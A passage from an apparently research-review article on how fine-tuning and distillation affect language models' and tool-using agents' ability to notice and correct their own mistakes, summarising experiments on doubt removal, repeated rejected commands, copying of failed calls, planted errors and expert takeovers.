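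Yin and colleagues' gains are also less impressive because the untrained Qwen3-8B already scored 62.1 per cent with long reasoning switched on. The training mostly brought out an ability that the model had but did not use in its short mode. The best trained version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 26.9 per cent, below the 36.9 per cent that the untrained model scored with long reasoning on.

### When doubt can go

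SDPO did not always do harm. On chemistry questions it gave shorter answers than GRPO, with fewer doubt words and higher accuracy. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that the 2,400 chemistry questions were of only six kinds, such as balancing a reaction or calculating a molecular weight, and the test questions were of the same six kinds. A model that has learned a reliable procedure for each kind gains little from reconsidering its approach. The maths problems were much more varied, and the researchers tested the models on competitions outside the training set.

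To test this explanation, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, with long reasoning switched off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 maths problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, further shortening began to hurt SDPO's training score compared with GRPO's. GRPO's answers grew longer as the number of problems increased.

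On AIME24 and MATH-500, which were not in the training data, SDPO lowered the model's scores more when there were fewer training problems. The runs with the smallest training sets also removed the most expressions of doubt. GRPO improved the model more as the number of problems grew. Even with the full training set, SDPO left the model below its starting score on unseen problems.

A small training set therefore does not make it safe to remove the model's doubt. That depends on whether the problems it is given later resemble the ones it trained on. A high training score does not show that they will, since SDPO's training scores rose fastest with the small sets that did the most harm on other problems.

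However, training on only one or eight problems reduces variety and also makes the model see each problem many more times, so some of the damage may come from memorising answers. An experiment could separate these effects by keeping the number of problems fixed and varying how many kinds they cover. The chemistry result is also about accuracy on routine questions, and a model could answer those well while getting worse at noticing an occasional mistake.

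### Contrary results and proposed repairs

Later experiments show that an informed teacher does not always reduce doubt. In *Purified OPSD*, a method similar to SDPO cut the number of doubt words in Qwen3-8B's test answers from 73,000 to 40,000, but raised it from 71,000 to 115,000 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. Doubt had fallen in that same model in Kim and colleagues' experiment. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* also reports a substantial rise in Qwen3-4B. The outcome evidently depends on details of the training as well as on the model.

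Most proposed fixes reduce the influence of the solution, most simply by showing the teacher less of it. When Kaur and colleagues gave the teacher only the final answer, the models' responses stayed closer to their original length and accuracy. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) also attributes the harm to the kind of information the teacher receives, and describes error messages, or a stronger model's actions without its reasoning, as partial information. *MASS* (2026) hides different parts of the solution in turn and keeps only the corrections rated reliable.

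Other methods change which tokens the student learns from. According to Kaur and colleagues, a recent version of one self-distillation method leaves words of deliberation out of the loss, which stabilises training. *Purified OPSD* estimates the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the reference solution alone and removes it. The number of doubt words then stayed near 70,000 for both of its models. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* intervenes only at positions where the student is uncertain, because its reasoning could take a different path there.

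Kaur and colleagues also found a way to avoid the loss without changing the teacher. They trained Qwen3-4B on attempts written with long reasoning switched off, then tested it with long reasoning on. Its average score was 59.0 per cent, almost unchanged from 59.1 before training. When it trained on long attempts instead, the score fell to 53.2. The method protected the model's existing reasoning but did not improve it, and they regard how to use solutions to train reasoning models as an open problem.

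Keeping doubt words near their original number does not show that the repaired models still correct their errors. Tsui's test with planted errors would.

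## Tool-using agents that repeat a rejected action

A failed command can reveal an error that a tool-using agent did not suspect, but this helps only if the agent then tries something different. Experiments with renamed commands suggest that fine-tuning on demonstrations can make agents less likely to do so, although simpler explanations may account for much of the result.

### The same tasks under new names

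A tool-using agent acts by writing commands from a list in its instructions. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it looks for products with "search" and selects them with "click". In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed such commands without changing the tasks. A small program replaced the old names in everything the agent read, and translated the agent's new commands back for the environment.

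In one version of the test, the new names are synonyms, so "click" becomes "press". In the other, they are meaningless symbols such as "z2", and the agent has to rely on the description of each command. If the agent uses an old name, the program rejects the command with an error message.

The test covers 16 environments from two collections, AgentBench and AgentGym, including household chores, science experiments, databases and word games. For AgentGym, the researchers fine-tuned four general models on AgentTraj-L, which was released with the collection and has 14,350 trajectories for the ten environments they tested. All of these trajectories use the original names, so none shows the environment rejecting "click" as an unknown command, though some may contain other mistakes.

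The table gives results for three environments with the original names and with synonyms. The last two columns count old commands per task after the change to synonyms.

| Environment and model | Score before fine-tuning, original → synonyms | Score after fine-tuning, original → synonyms | Old commands per task, before fine-tuning | Old commands per task, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
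| ALFWorld (household chores), Gemma3-4B | 7.5 → 7.0 | 30.5 → 10.5 | 0.01 | 5.51 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma3-12B | 22.5 → 25.0 | 46.0 → 31.5 | 0.00 | 1.76 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 46.0 → 47.0 | 51.0 → 36.5 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-14B | 50.5 → 49.0 | 55.0 → 44.0 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| SciWorld (science experiments), Gemma3-4B | 48.3 → 41.9 | 82.2 → 53.0 | 0.15 | 13.22 |
| SciWorld, Gemma3-12B | 38.7 → 35.8 | 84.7 → 57.1 | 0.05 | 8.27 |
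| SciWorld, Qwen3-8B | 60.1 → 55.3 | 86.2 → 67.1 | 0.01 | 3.69 |
| SciWorld, Qwen3-14B | 54.6 → 51.2 | 81.2 → 65.5 | 0.03 | 3.90 |
| WebShop, Gemma3-4B | 28.3 → 11.6 | 85.8 → 50.6 | 0.43 | 4.02 |
| WebShop, Gemma3-12B | 16.0 → 15.6 | 86.5 → 78.0 | 0.00 | 1.45 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-8B | 10.8 → 13.3 | 86.4 → 80.4 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-14B | 9.6 → 9.4 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

Before fine-tuning, the new names usually made little difference. After fine-tuning, they lowered every model's score in all three environments. In SciWorld and WebShop, the models still did better with the new names than they had before fine-tuning, so part of what they had learned carried over. In ALFWorld, both Qwen3 models did worse with the new names than they had before fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B went from 47.0 to 36.5 per cent with synonyms, and from 52.0 to 37.5 per cent with symbols.

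The drops on AgentBench are larger but harder to interpret. When the names were symbols, AgentLM-70B, a Llama 2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned on AgentBench trajectories, fell from 50.2 to 2.3 on AgentBench's version of WebShop. Gu and colleagues did not test Llama 2 without the fine-tuning. GPT-5-mini, which they list among the untrained agents, also fell from 36.2 to 1.25, so scores on this task can collapse without training on its trajectories.

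### What the agents did after a rejection

In a WebShop task to find a men's dress shirt, a fine-tuned agent used "click" on a filter and got an error message with an instruction to use "press" instead. It then used "click" on a size and got the same message. In an ALFWorld task, another agent tried "go to desk 1", received an instruction to use "navigate to", and then tried "go to drawer 1". Both agents changed the object of the command but kept the rejected verb.

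The counts in the table suggest that such cases are common after fine-tuning and very rare before it. The one large exception is a set of database queries on which Gemma3-4B used the old name 6.91 times per task before fine-tuning and 0.41 times after.

However, the counts include both the first use of an old name and any repeats. SciWorld has 26 commands, so an agent that learned from every rejection could still use many old names once each. WebShop has only two commands, so such an agent would make at most two old calls per task. Gemma3-4B averaged 4.02 on WebShop, so it must have repeated names that the program had already rejected. The other three models averaged fewer than two, so their averages don't show whether they repeated any.

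Repeated use of the original names also doesn't explain all of the lost points. Qwen3-14B completed 38 fewer of the 200 ALFWorld tasks when symbols replaced the original names, but it used an original name only about 56 times in total, too few for long loops in most of the tasks it lost.

Even so, the result is some evidence that fine-tuning made agents less responsive to errors. The error message clearly identifies the fault and gives the replacement, and the demonstrations gave the models no practice in changing a command's name after a rejection. But the untrained models read the list and started with the right names, so they hardly ever received the error message. Their low counts therefore do not show how they would have responded to it.

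### Memorised wording

The agents may simply have memorised the old words. WebShop demonstrations always use "click" to select things, never "press", and the renamed task looks so much like the original that the agents are likely to keep using "click".

Gu and colleagues tested for such a habit without any rejections by making both names valid. They measured preference by

R = exp( average over tasks of log[(n_old + 1) / (n_new + 1)] )

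where n_old and n_new are the numbers of times the agent uses old and new names in a task. A value of 1 means no preference. In SciWorld, R was between 0.22 and 0.88 for the four untrained models and between 2.65 and 7.69 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models preferred the old names even though nothing had gone wrong, so at least part of the effect concerns wording and not the response to errors.

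Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, give stronger evidence for this explanation. On WebShop, changing the commands "search" and "click" to "find" and "press" cut AgentLM-7B's score from 78.9 to 5.5. The researchers then trained a copy of the agent to make the same choices as the original when the commands had arbitrary names. With "find" and "press", the copy scored 76.0. The original agent therefore had the skill to shop, but that skill depended on particular words. The extra training covered which command to choose, not what to do after a rejection, so the copy probably succeeded by avoiding the first error. When the researchers swapped the names, so that "search" meant "click" and vice versa, both the original and the copy scored zero.

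It is less clear when agents memorise names. Gu and colleagues suggest that they do so when they must learn many commands from limited data, as in SciWorld. But the fine-tuned models almost never used old names in the weather environment, which has 19 commands and only 311 training trajectories. This is weak evidence against the suggestion, because there were only 20 test tasks.

More training does not reliably remove the habit. Over eight passes of training on AgentBench trajectories, Qwen3-8B's score on database tasks with new names first fell and later recovered. In a similar run on SciWorld, the gap between scores with old and new names remained to the end.

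### A failed call as text to copy

Memorised wording explains why the model first issues an old command better than it explains why the model repeats it, because after a rejection the context includes the correct name. But the context also includes the failed command, and language models tend to repeat text from their context. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether this tendency outweighs the effect of the error message.

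Most agent software adds a failed call and its error message to the context and asks the model to continue. Gumaan compared the probability of the same call before and after that addition:

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o)

Here a is the failed call, C is the context before it, and o is the error message. The record of the failure makes the call less likely if G is positive, as intended, and more likely if G is negative.

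Gumaan tested six small instruction-tuned models: SmolLM2 with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B. The main test was a simulated office with twelve tools for working with data such as files, contacts and calendars. Gumaan created the failed calls by altering correct ones, for example by changing "find_contact" to "find_contacts", so that every model could face the same mistakes.

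G was negative for all six models and averaged −17.4, which corresponds to multiplying the odds of each token in the call by about 2.8. Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the four calls' combined probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always chose the most probable token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19 per cent of cases, compared with none before the failure. The smallest model did so in 43 per cent of cases, while Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never did.

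To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the system had recorded the call. The change from no record to this neutral record measures the effect of having the call in the context. The further change from the neutral note to the error message measures the effect of learning that the call failed:

−G = copying effect + message effect

For the largest SmolLM2 model, copying contributed 11.67 of the total 13.91, and the error message contributed the other 2.24. Across the models, copying accounted for 83 per cent of the total. In the office test, the error message made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the faulty argument again. In a second test, on repairing Python programs, the error output made repetition slightly less likely, but copying had a much larger effect.

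A model is more likely to make a call that appears more often in its context. An error message that quoted the failed call added 0.71 to the call's log-probability, roughly doubling its probability. A second failure of the same call added 3.33. An instruction not to repeat failed calls did not measurably change this probability.

As a control, Gumaan put a different wrong call and its failure in the context, then measured the probability of the original wrong call. That probability was far lower than when the original call was in the context, so having just any failed call there is not enough to produce the full effect.

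Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, carry out 24 tasks by itself. Of its failed actions, 31 per cent were exact repeats of earlier failures. Blocking any call that had already failed reduced this share to 8 per cent, but the model still completed 42 per cent of the tasks, the same as before. In one task, it kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message to it instead of finding the mistake.

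### How much copying could explain

An agent's first "click" after the action is renamed "press" must come from training rather than copying, because the old name no longer appears in its instructions. Once the program rejects that call, the agent's context contains "click" twice, in the call and in the error message, and each further attempt adds two more copies. The agent could then keep repeating "click" by copying it, even if fine-tuning had not changed how it responds to errors.

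A fine-tuned model could issue many more old commands than the original model even if both respond to rejection in the same way. Suppose, using invented figures, that both models have an 80 per cent chance of repeating an old command after each rejection, so a run of old commands lasts five calls on average. If the original model starts such a run in 1 per cent of tasks and the fine-tuned model in 80 per cent, they will average 0.05 and 4 old commands per task, an eightyfold difference.

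The strength of copying in Gu and colleagues' agents is uncertain. Their models had 4 to 14 billion parameters, while Gumaan tested none above 1.7 billion and found that copying weakened as model size increased within a family. Gumaan also measured the repetition of whole calls, whereas the agents in the two transcripts kept only the verb. Gumaan did not compare models before and after training on trajectories, so fine-tuning may also strengthen copying. An experimenter could test this by putting the same rejected command and error message into a model's context before and after fine-tuning, and comparing how often each version switches to the new name.

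### Successful demonstrations can also reduce loops

In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 491 successful attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to repair software. In most cases, fine-tuning made the agents less likely to get stuck, defined as taking the same action three times in a row. If imitating successful trajectories generally made agents ignore failures, loops should have become more common even though the commands kept their names.

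The 7-billion-parameter model's share of stuck attempts fell from 39.6 to 21.0 per cent on one test set and from 47.0 to 31.0 per cent on another. The 14-billion-parameter model's share also fell on both sets. The largest model's share fell on the first set but rose slightly on the second, from 16.7 to 18.1 per cent.

Pan and colleagues' finding shows that imitation need not increase repetition, at least when the starting model often gets stuck and the demonstrators rarely do. But they selected the attempts by their results, so some probably contain errors and recoveries, and the finding does not show what effect error-free demonstrations would have.

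A successful trajectory can also teach repetition directly. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes attempts that passed every test even though the agent had read files in small pieces through many nearly identical actions. Training on these attempts reinforced the looping, so the researchers removed any trajectory with three identical actions in a row. Reinforcement learning does not necessarily fix the problem. In *Gradient Coupling* (2025), repeated actions did not become less consistent during training with GRPO, and some became more consistent. *MobileWeave* (2026) reports that phone-control models frequently loop after imitation fine-tuning and attributes this to a gap in the training data.

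### Web agents that stopped writing their reasoning

*Fine-Tuning Web Agents*, a 2024 workshop paper by Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues, reported a broader loss. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two larger models' successful attempts at office tasks in a web browser, such as filling in forms. They concluded that the model had lost reasoning abilities it gained in pretraining.

The evidence for this comes from reading the agent's attempts at three points in training with one learning rate. The agent performed best after 5,120 training samples. After 10,240, it completed only one task and had stopped writing its reasoning before it acted. After 15,360, it still wrote no reasoning. At both later points, whenever the task was to change the current user, the agent began by clicking on an element labelled "a324". That label came from an example in its instructions and was unrelated to the page.

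The example shows an agent correcting itself. After failing to select a year from a menu, the agent suspects that the menu works differently and tries clicking on it. The fine-tuned agent copied the click without the reasoning behind it.

This is a severe failure, but Caccia and colleagues did not count how often the agent noticed or repaired an error at any stage. They suggest two causes: the smaller model was trained on situations that the larger models had reached but it might not, and it forgot earlier abilities. They also collected some attempts without written reasoning. If the training set for this run included those attempts, the model may have learned from them to skip the reasoning.

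In a separate comparison, training only on attempts with written reasoning gave the best results. The trained model's success rate was nearly 15 per cent higher than the starting model's, and almost 5 per cent higher than with the next best training set. These attempts were all successful too, so imitating success did not by itself cause the collapse.

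## Adding mistakes and corrections to the demonstrations

If error-free demonstrations weaken self-checking, developers can add demonstrations in which the agent corrects a mistake. The mistakes can come from a program that plants them, from another model, or from the model being trained. Bu and colleagues found that the source of the mistakes mattered for agents that control computers. Experiments in mathematics, software repair and tool use help explain why.

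### Which steps the model trains on

When a demonstration contains a mistake, the model should learn to correct the mistake but not to make it. Suppose a coding agent is fixing a program that makes invoices a cent too high, and it changes the wrong line at step 3. The table shows which of the agent's steps each of four training methods would use.

| Step | What the agent does | Plain imitation | Outcome filtering | Loss masking | Expert takeover |
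|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the tests, and one fails by a cent | trained | trained | trained | context only |
| 2 | Opens the file that calculates totals | trained | trained | trained | context only |
| 3 | Lowers the tax rate, and a second test fails | trained | trained | context only | context only |
| 4 | Writes that the tax rate was right, and restores it | trained | trained | trained | trained |
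| 5 | Rounds the total instead of each item, and all tests pass | trained | trained | trained | trained |

All four methods minimise the same loss with different weights:

L(θ) = −Σ_i m_i log π_θ(a_i | h_i)

Here a_i is what the agent writes at step i, including its thought and action, and h_i is everything before it. The weight m_i is 1 if the model trains on the step and 0 if the step only serves as context for later ones. The output of the tests always has weight 0, because the agent did not write it.

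Outcome filtering keeps all five steps of this trajectory, as plain imitation does, because the tests pass at the end. If the agent had given up after step 3, plain imitation would still have trained on all three steps, while outcome filtering would have discarded them. A filter that accepts only error-free trajectories would discard all five steps, including the repair.

Loss masking sets the wrong step's weight in the loss to 0, much like switching learning off during ALVINN's deliberate swerves. This is easy with text if someone knows which step was wrong. Expert takeover doesn't require knowing that. A weaker model, the student, writes steps 1 to 3, a stronger model writes the rest, and the student trains only on the stronger model's part. However, this also removes the student's good steps, 1 and 2, from the loss.

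Masking lowers the probability that the model learns to give a mistake. Suppose the data contains 200 situations like the one before step 3, and the agent makes the wrong edit in 10 of them. Without masking, the loss is smallest when the model gives the wrong edit a probability of 5 per cent. With masking, only the 190 good edits count towards the loss, and the best probability for the wrong one is zero. A probability of 5 per cent does no harm if the model always takes its most probable action, but it does if the model samples its actions. If a mistake is so common in the data that it becomes the most probable action, it does harm in both cases.

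### Planted mistakes

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in two tasks where a program can check every step: written multiplication of four-digit numbers, and four-by-four Sudoku in which each move fills a cell where only one number fits. They used three small chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each.

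The researchers trained two copies of each model, one only on correct solutions and the other on a mixture in which a fifth of the solutions contained one to four planted errors. To plant an error, a program replaced a correct step with a wrong one, added the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake", and then gave the correct step. Loss masking kept the model from training on the wrong step.

The researchers modelled the planted errors on ones that fine-tuned models make, such as a dropped carry. To check how closely they matched in multiplication, the researchers collected 100 real errors from each model and had the program that planted errors generate 10,000 at the place where each one occurred. The program reproduced between 95 and 99 per cent of the real errors digit for digit at least once.

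Even so, the planted errors improved multiplication accuracy by less than 5 points. In Sudoku, the Qwen and Llama models gained about 10 points and the Gemma model gained nothing.

To find out why, Wu, Kapur and colleagues cut solutions off immediately after the first error and let the models continue. They had planted some of the errors, and the others were real errors made by the copy trained only on correct solutions. In Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94 per cent of the planted errors but only 8 per cent of the real ones. In multiplication, the Gemma model recognised 83 per cent of the planted errors and 20 per cent of the real ones. The Qwen model did best in multiplication, where it recognised all the planted errors and 78 per cent of the real ones. But it corrected only 40 per cent of the real errors, compared with 99 per cent of the planted ones.

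In this last case, the model therefore admitted a mistake but failed to correct it in 38 of every 100 attempts. Sometimes it wrote "Ah! I made a mistake" and then repeated the same wrong step. The paper says this almost always happens when a model recognises an error without correcting it. However, it also reports that in multiplication, the Qwen model repeated its error in a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct one, which is at most 15 of those 38. Neither giving the correction more weight in the loss nor sampling less probable tokens helped.

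### Why real errors are harder to catch

A model's real errors occur where it assigns a high probability to a wrong step. The program chose where to plant errors at random, so most planted errors are in places where the model would have had no difficulty.

Suppose a model checks a step by working it out again. If it gets 95 per cent of randomly chosen steps right, its second calculation will nearly always contradict a planted error. But at the steps it got wrong itself, it might arrive at the same wrong number 70 per cent of the time, so the check would expose only 30 per cent of those errors. Even if something else reveals the mistake, the model still has to recalculate the step, and will usually get the wrong number again. These figures are invented, but checking this way would produce both the drop in recognition and the repeated mistakes.

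Wu, Kapur and colleagues first suspected that checking a multiplication step was as hard as doing it. They chose Sudoku because checking a move against its row, column and block is easier than finding the move. Recognition of real errors fell sharply in Sudoku too, so the difficulty of checking cannot be the whole explanation. They also suggest that a model may learn to calculate and to verify separately, without learning to use the result of the verification to change the calculation.

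### Imitating corrections in a larger model

A year earlier, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind had met the same obstacle in a much more capable model. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, they had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt competition-style maths problems twice. Between the attempts, they told the model that its solution might contain an error, but not whether it did.

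The researchers tried two kinds of imitation fine-tuning. The first used the model's own pairs of attempts, keeping only those in which a wrong first answer became right. The second paired any wrong solution to a problem with any right one, as if the right one were a correction. The researchers also made versions of both datasets that included pairs in which both answers were right. All figures in the table are shares of the 500 test problems.

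| Training data | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers made right | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers kept right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong and right solutions paired | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers kept right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
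| Reinforcement learning (SCoRe) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The model trained on its successful corrections changed more right answers to wrong ones than before. Every example in its data corrected a wrong answer, so none showed when to leave an answer unchanged. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed the same nearly stopped these errors, but it also halved the number of wrong answers the model corrected. Adding them to the paired solutions produced a model that never corrected a wrong answer. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", meaning that the model makes its best attempt first and then changes little or nothing.

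This paper is also the source of the earlier finding that such training helps a model correct its starting model's errors but not its own new ones. In a programming test, training on pairs raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing faulty programs by another model, PaLM 2, from 47.3 to 59.8 per cent. But when it revised its own programs, its second attempts were 1.8 points worse than its first, whereas before the training they had been 3.0 points better.

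Their alternative, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, which removes the mismatch but not the collapse. Ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts also produced a model that rarely changed its answer. SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, training rewards only a right second attempt, while a penalty on KL divergence holds the first attempt close to the starting model's. In the second stage, it rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

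bonus = α · (r₂ − r₁)

The rewards r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If α is 2, the reward for the second attempt is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right answer, and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Without the bonus, the gain from the first attempt to the second fell from 4.4 to 2.6 points. When the researchers replaced reinforcement learning in the second stage with imitation of successful corrections, the gain was 2.2 points.

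SCoRe mainly taught the model to leave right answers alone. The change in accuracy from the first attempt to the second rose by 15.6 points, from −11.2 to 4.4. Of this, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. The share of wrong first answers that the model corrected rose from about 10 to 14.5 per cent, so most stayed wrong.

### Corrections in pretraining

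These experiments all introduced corrections after pretraining. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, added deliberate mistakes to the pretraining data and obtained large gains.

The researchers trained models on program-generated word problems with no difficult arithmetic. A solution works out one quantity after another, and each may depend on several earlier ones. The models' most common mistake is to start on a quantity before working out everything it depends on. To plant such a mistake, a program inserted the name of a quantity that could not be calculated yet, added a special token that means "go back", then continued with the correct step. They varied the probability of a planted mistake before each step from 1 to 50 per cent.

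All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more mistakes in their data trained on fewer problems, but they still did better. No training problem needed more than 15 operations. On one set of problems that needed 23, accuracy rose from 78 per cent with error-free data to 94 per cent with the highest rate of mistakes.

Masking the mistakes barely changed accuracy. At the highest rate of planted mistakes, average accuracy over all the tests was 97.7 per cent with masking and 97.5 per cent without. The models also did not learn to make many mistakes. When the chance of a planted mistake was 20 per cent, the correct step was still more likely, and the model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. But at 50 per cent, a model trained without masking went back two to four times.

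Adding the corrections later worked much less well. Ye and colleagues took models pretrained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned them with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. They used data with a mistake rate of 20 per cent:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on error-free solutions | 91.8% |
| The same, then the smallest LoRA on corrections, without masking | 85.2% |
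| The same, then the smallest LoRA on corrections, with masking | 90.5% |
| The same, then the best LoRA setting for this data | 92.9% |
| The same, then training of all parameters on corrections | 96.9% |
| Pretraining on solutions with corrections | 96.2% |

Training all the parameters did work, but it used as many tokens as pretraining. Ye and colleagues therefore consider it continued pretraining and advise developers to put corrections into the pretraining data. The table also shows that masking can matter in fine-tuning even when it is unnecessary in pretraining.

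Another of their experiments shows that detecting an error is easier than correcting it. They trained a small classifier on the internal states of models that had seen only correct solutions. For any given quantity, the classifier could tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether the model was ready to calculate it. But when the model had just named a wrong quantity itself, the classifier detected this only about 60 per cent of the time. As with the planted errors in multiplication and Sudoku, performance on errors in general poorly predicted performance on the model's own errors. When the researchers used the classifier to make the model back up and retry at random, accuracy on one hard set rose only from 78 to 80 per cent.

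### When planted mistakes carry over

Adding mistakes during training also helped self-driving systems that came after ALVINN. Wu, Kapur and colleagues cite one from 2025 that learned from correct driving and drifted until it straddled the lane boundary. Its developers fixed the drift by shifting the camera position during training. GUI-Reflection's constructed errors may have helped phone-control models in a similar way.

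Corrections learned from planted errors should transfer best when the mistake leaves visible evidence and the repair doesn't depend on the ability that failed. In driving, the camera image shows that the car is off centre, and it looks much the same whether software moved the view or the network steered badly. The right response depends only on where the car is. Opening the wrong app on a phone also leaves visible evidence, because the app is on the screen. But a wrong multiplication step can be detected only by redoing the calculation, which the model has just got wrong.

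Ye and colleagues' problems lie somewhere between these cases. A model can spot the mistake only if it keeps track of which quantities it has worked out. But the planted errors are the kind their models mostly make, and the correction comes as soon as the model has named the quantity, before any calculation. According to Ye and colleagues, this is also when the model is most able to notice the mistake, because it then focuses on how to calculate that quantity. The amount of training also differs greatly, because their models learned from mistakes throughout pretraining, while Wu, Kapur and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 40,000 examples.

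Their gain may also come partly from the model avoiding mistakes, not just correcting them. An example in which a wrong quantity comes before the signal to go back teaches the model which quantities are not ready, and this could help it avoid choosing them. Ye and colleagues measured final accuracy and how often models went back, but did not separate the errors a model corrected from the errors it avoided.

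Even crude planted mistakes helped in this setting. When the program inserted a quantity from a later step of the same solution too early, average accuracy rose from 91.8 to as much as 95.5 per cent, although some of these "mistakes" were harmless changes of order. But with a mistake rate of 50 per cent, accuracy fell to about 74 per cent. A false alarm after a correct step teaches the model to reject correct work, and a high rate of planted mistakes produces many false alarms.

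Tsui fine-tuned a chat model on 5,306 reasoning traces, which greatly reduced its blind spot. However, the tests used planted errors, which differ from real ones, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to errors the model makes itself.

### An expert that takes over from the student

To train on the student's own mistakes, a developer has to let it make some. *On-policy expert corrections*, the method behind the last column of the first table, does this for agents that repair software. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* gives the procedure:

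1. The student starts work on a task.
2. At a randomly chosen turn between 0 and 30, a stronger model takes over. It receives the history in its own usual format, with no hint that another model wrote it.
3. The expert works until the task ends, and a program runs the tests.
4. The developer keeps the trajectories that pass, removes those with long runs of repeated actions, and masks everything the student wrote.
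5. The student trains on the expert's part.

In DAgger, the expert gives a single action in each situation, which makes it hard to judge whether the advice was good. In this method, the expert finishes the task, so developers can still filter demonstrations by whether they succeed. Scale AI adds that the developer needs only the text the expert writes. On-policy distillation also requires the expert's probabilities for the student's tokens, which are not available for most commercial models.

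The larger student, with 32 billion parameters, had already trained on 2,000 trajectories by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It solved 31.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Further training gave these results:

| Further training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 3,000 expert trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 expert trajectories | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 expert trajectories | 40.0% |
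| The same, without masking the student's part | 31.8% |
| The same, without removing repetitive trajectories | 36.4% |

Replacing about a third of the expert's trajectories with takeovers, while keeping the total number nearly the same, helped the student solve 20 more problems out of 500. Without masking, almost all the benefit of the training disappeared. But a student with 7 billion parameters solved 17 per cent of a smaller test set with or without masking.

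Masking mattered in this case but not in Ye and colleagues' pretraining, possibly because it covered much more text here. Each mistake planted in Ye and colleagues' data was a single phrase, immediately followed by a correction. A student may write dozens of turns before the expert takes over, and without masking it trains on all its poor habits in those turns. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student on its own complete, successful trajectories also severely reduced its performance, even after the repetitive ones were removed.

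The gain over plain imitation is good evidence that it helps to train in situations the student reaches. It's weaker evidence that the student learned to recover from mistakes, because the takeover happens at random and the student may not have made any. In one example, though, the expert found a bug that the student had failed to find in 29 turns. If such recoveries were the main benefit, training on later takeovers should help more, since there is more time for something to go wrong. With 744 training examples in each case, takeovers at turns 16 to 30 gave a score of 32.6 per cent and those at turns 0 to 6 gave 31.0 per cent. The difference of eight problems is in the expected direction but too small to settle whether recoveries are the main benefit.

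The remaining failures, which GPT-5 sorted by cause, show no clear improvement in recovery either. Among failed runs that ended without a submitted fix, 50.0 per cent were stuck in a loop when the model had been trained on expert trajectories alone, and 53.7 per cent when it had been trained on the best mixture with takeovers.

### A teacher that corrects one step at a time

If an expert takes over permanently, the demonstration shows only one correction, because the expert completes the rest of the task. A teacher can instead correct a single step and hand control back, so that the student continues and makes its next mistake. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a version of this method, called STeP, in *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*. They applied it to Llama-2-7B-chat on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop)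 and science experiments (SciWorld).

The researchers first fine-tuned a chat model on half of a set of successful expert trajectories, then had it attempt the tasks from the other half. After each action, a larger model, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, was given the environment's response and judged whether the action was right. If not, the larger model wrote a first-person reflection and the next action, and the agent continued from there. The researchers kept 708 trajectories that succeeded and contained at least one such correction. They then started again from the original chat model and trained it on these trajectories and the first half of the expert ones, masking the steps that the larger model had judged wrong.

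| Training data | Average reward (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Half of the expert trajectories | 0.624 |
| All of the expert trajectories | 0.636 |
| Half of them, plus 708 with corrections, unmasked | 0.665 |
| Half of them, plus 708 with corrections, masked | 0.672 |

The 708 trajectories with corrections raised the average reward by 0.048, four times as much as the remaining expert trajectories did. This comparison is closer than most to the one needed here, because it compares adding corrections with adding more successful demonstrations. The paper reports a 9.2 per cent gain over all expert trajectories, but that figure matches the average for WebShop and the two sets of unfamiliar tasks. The averages in the table give a gain of 5.7 per cent.

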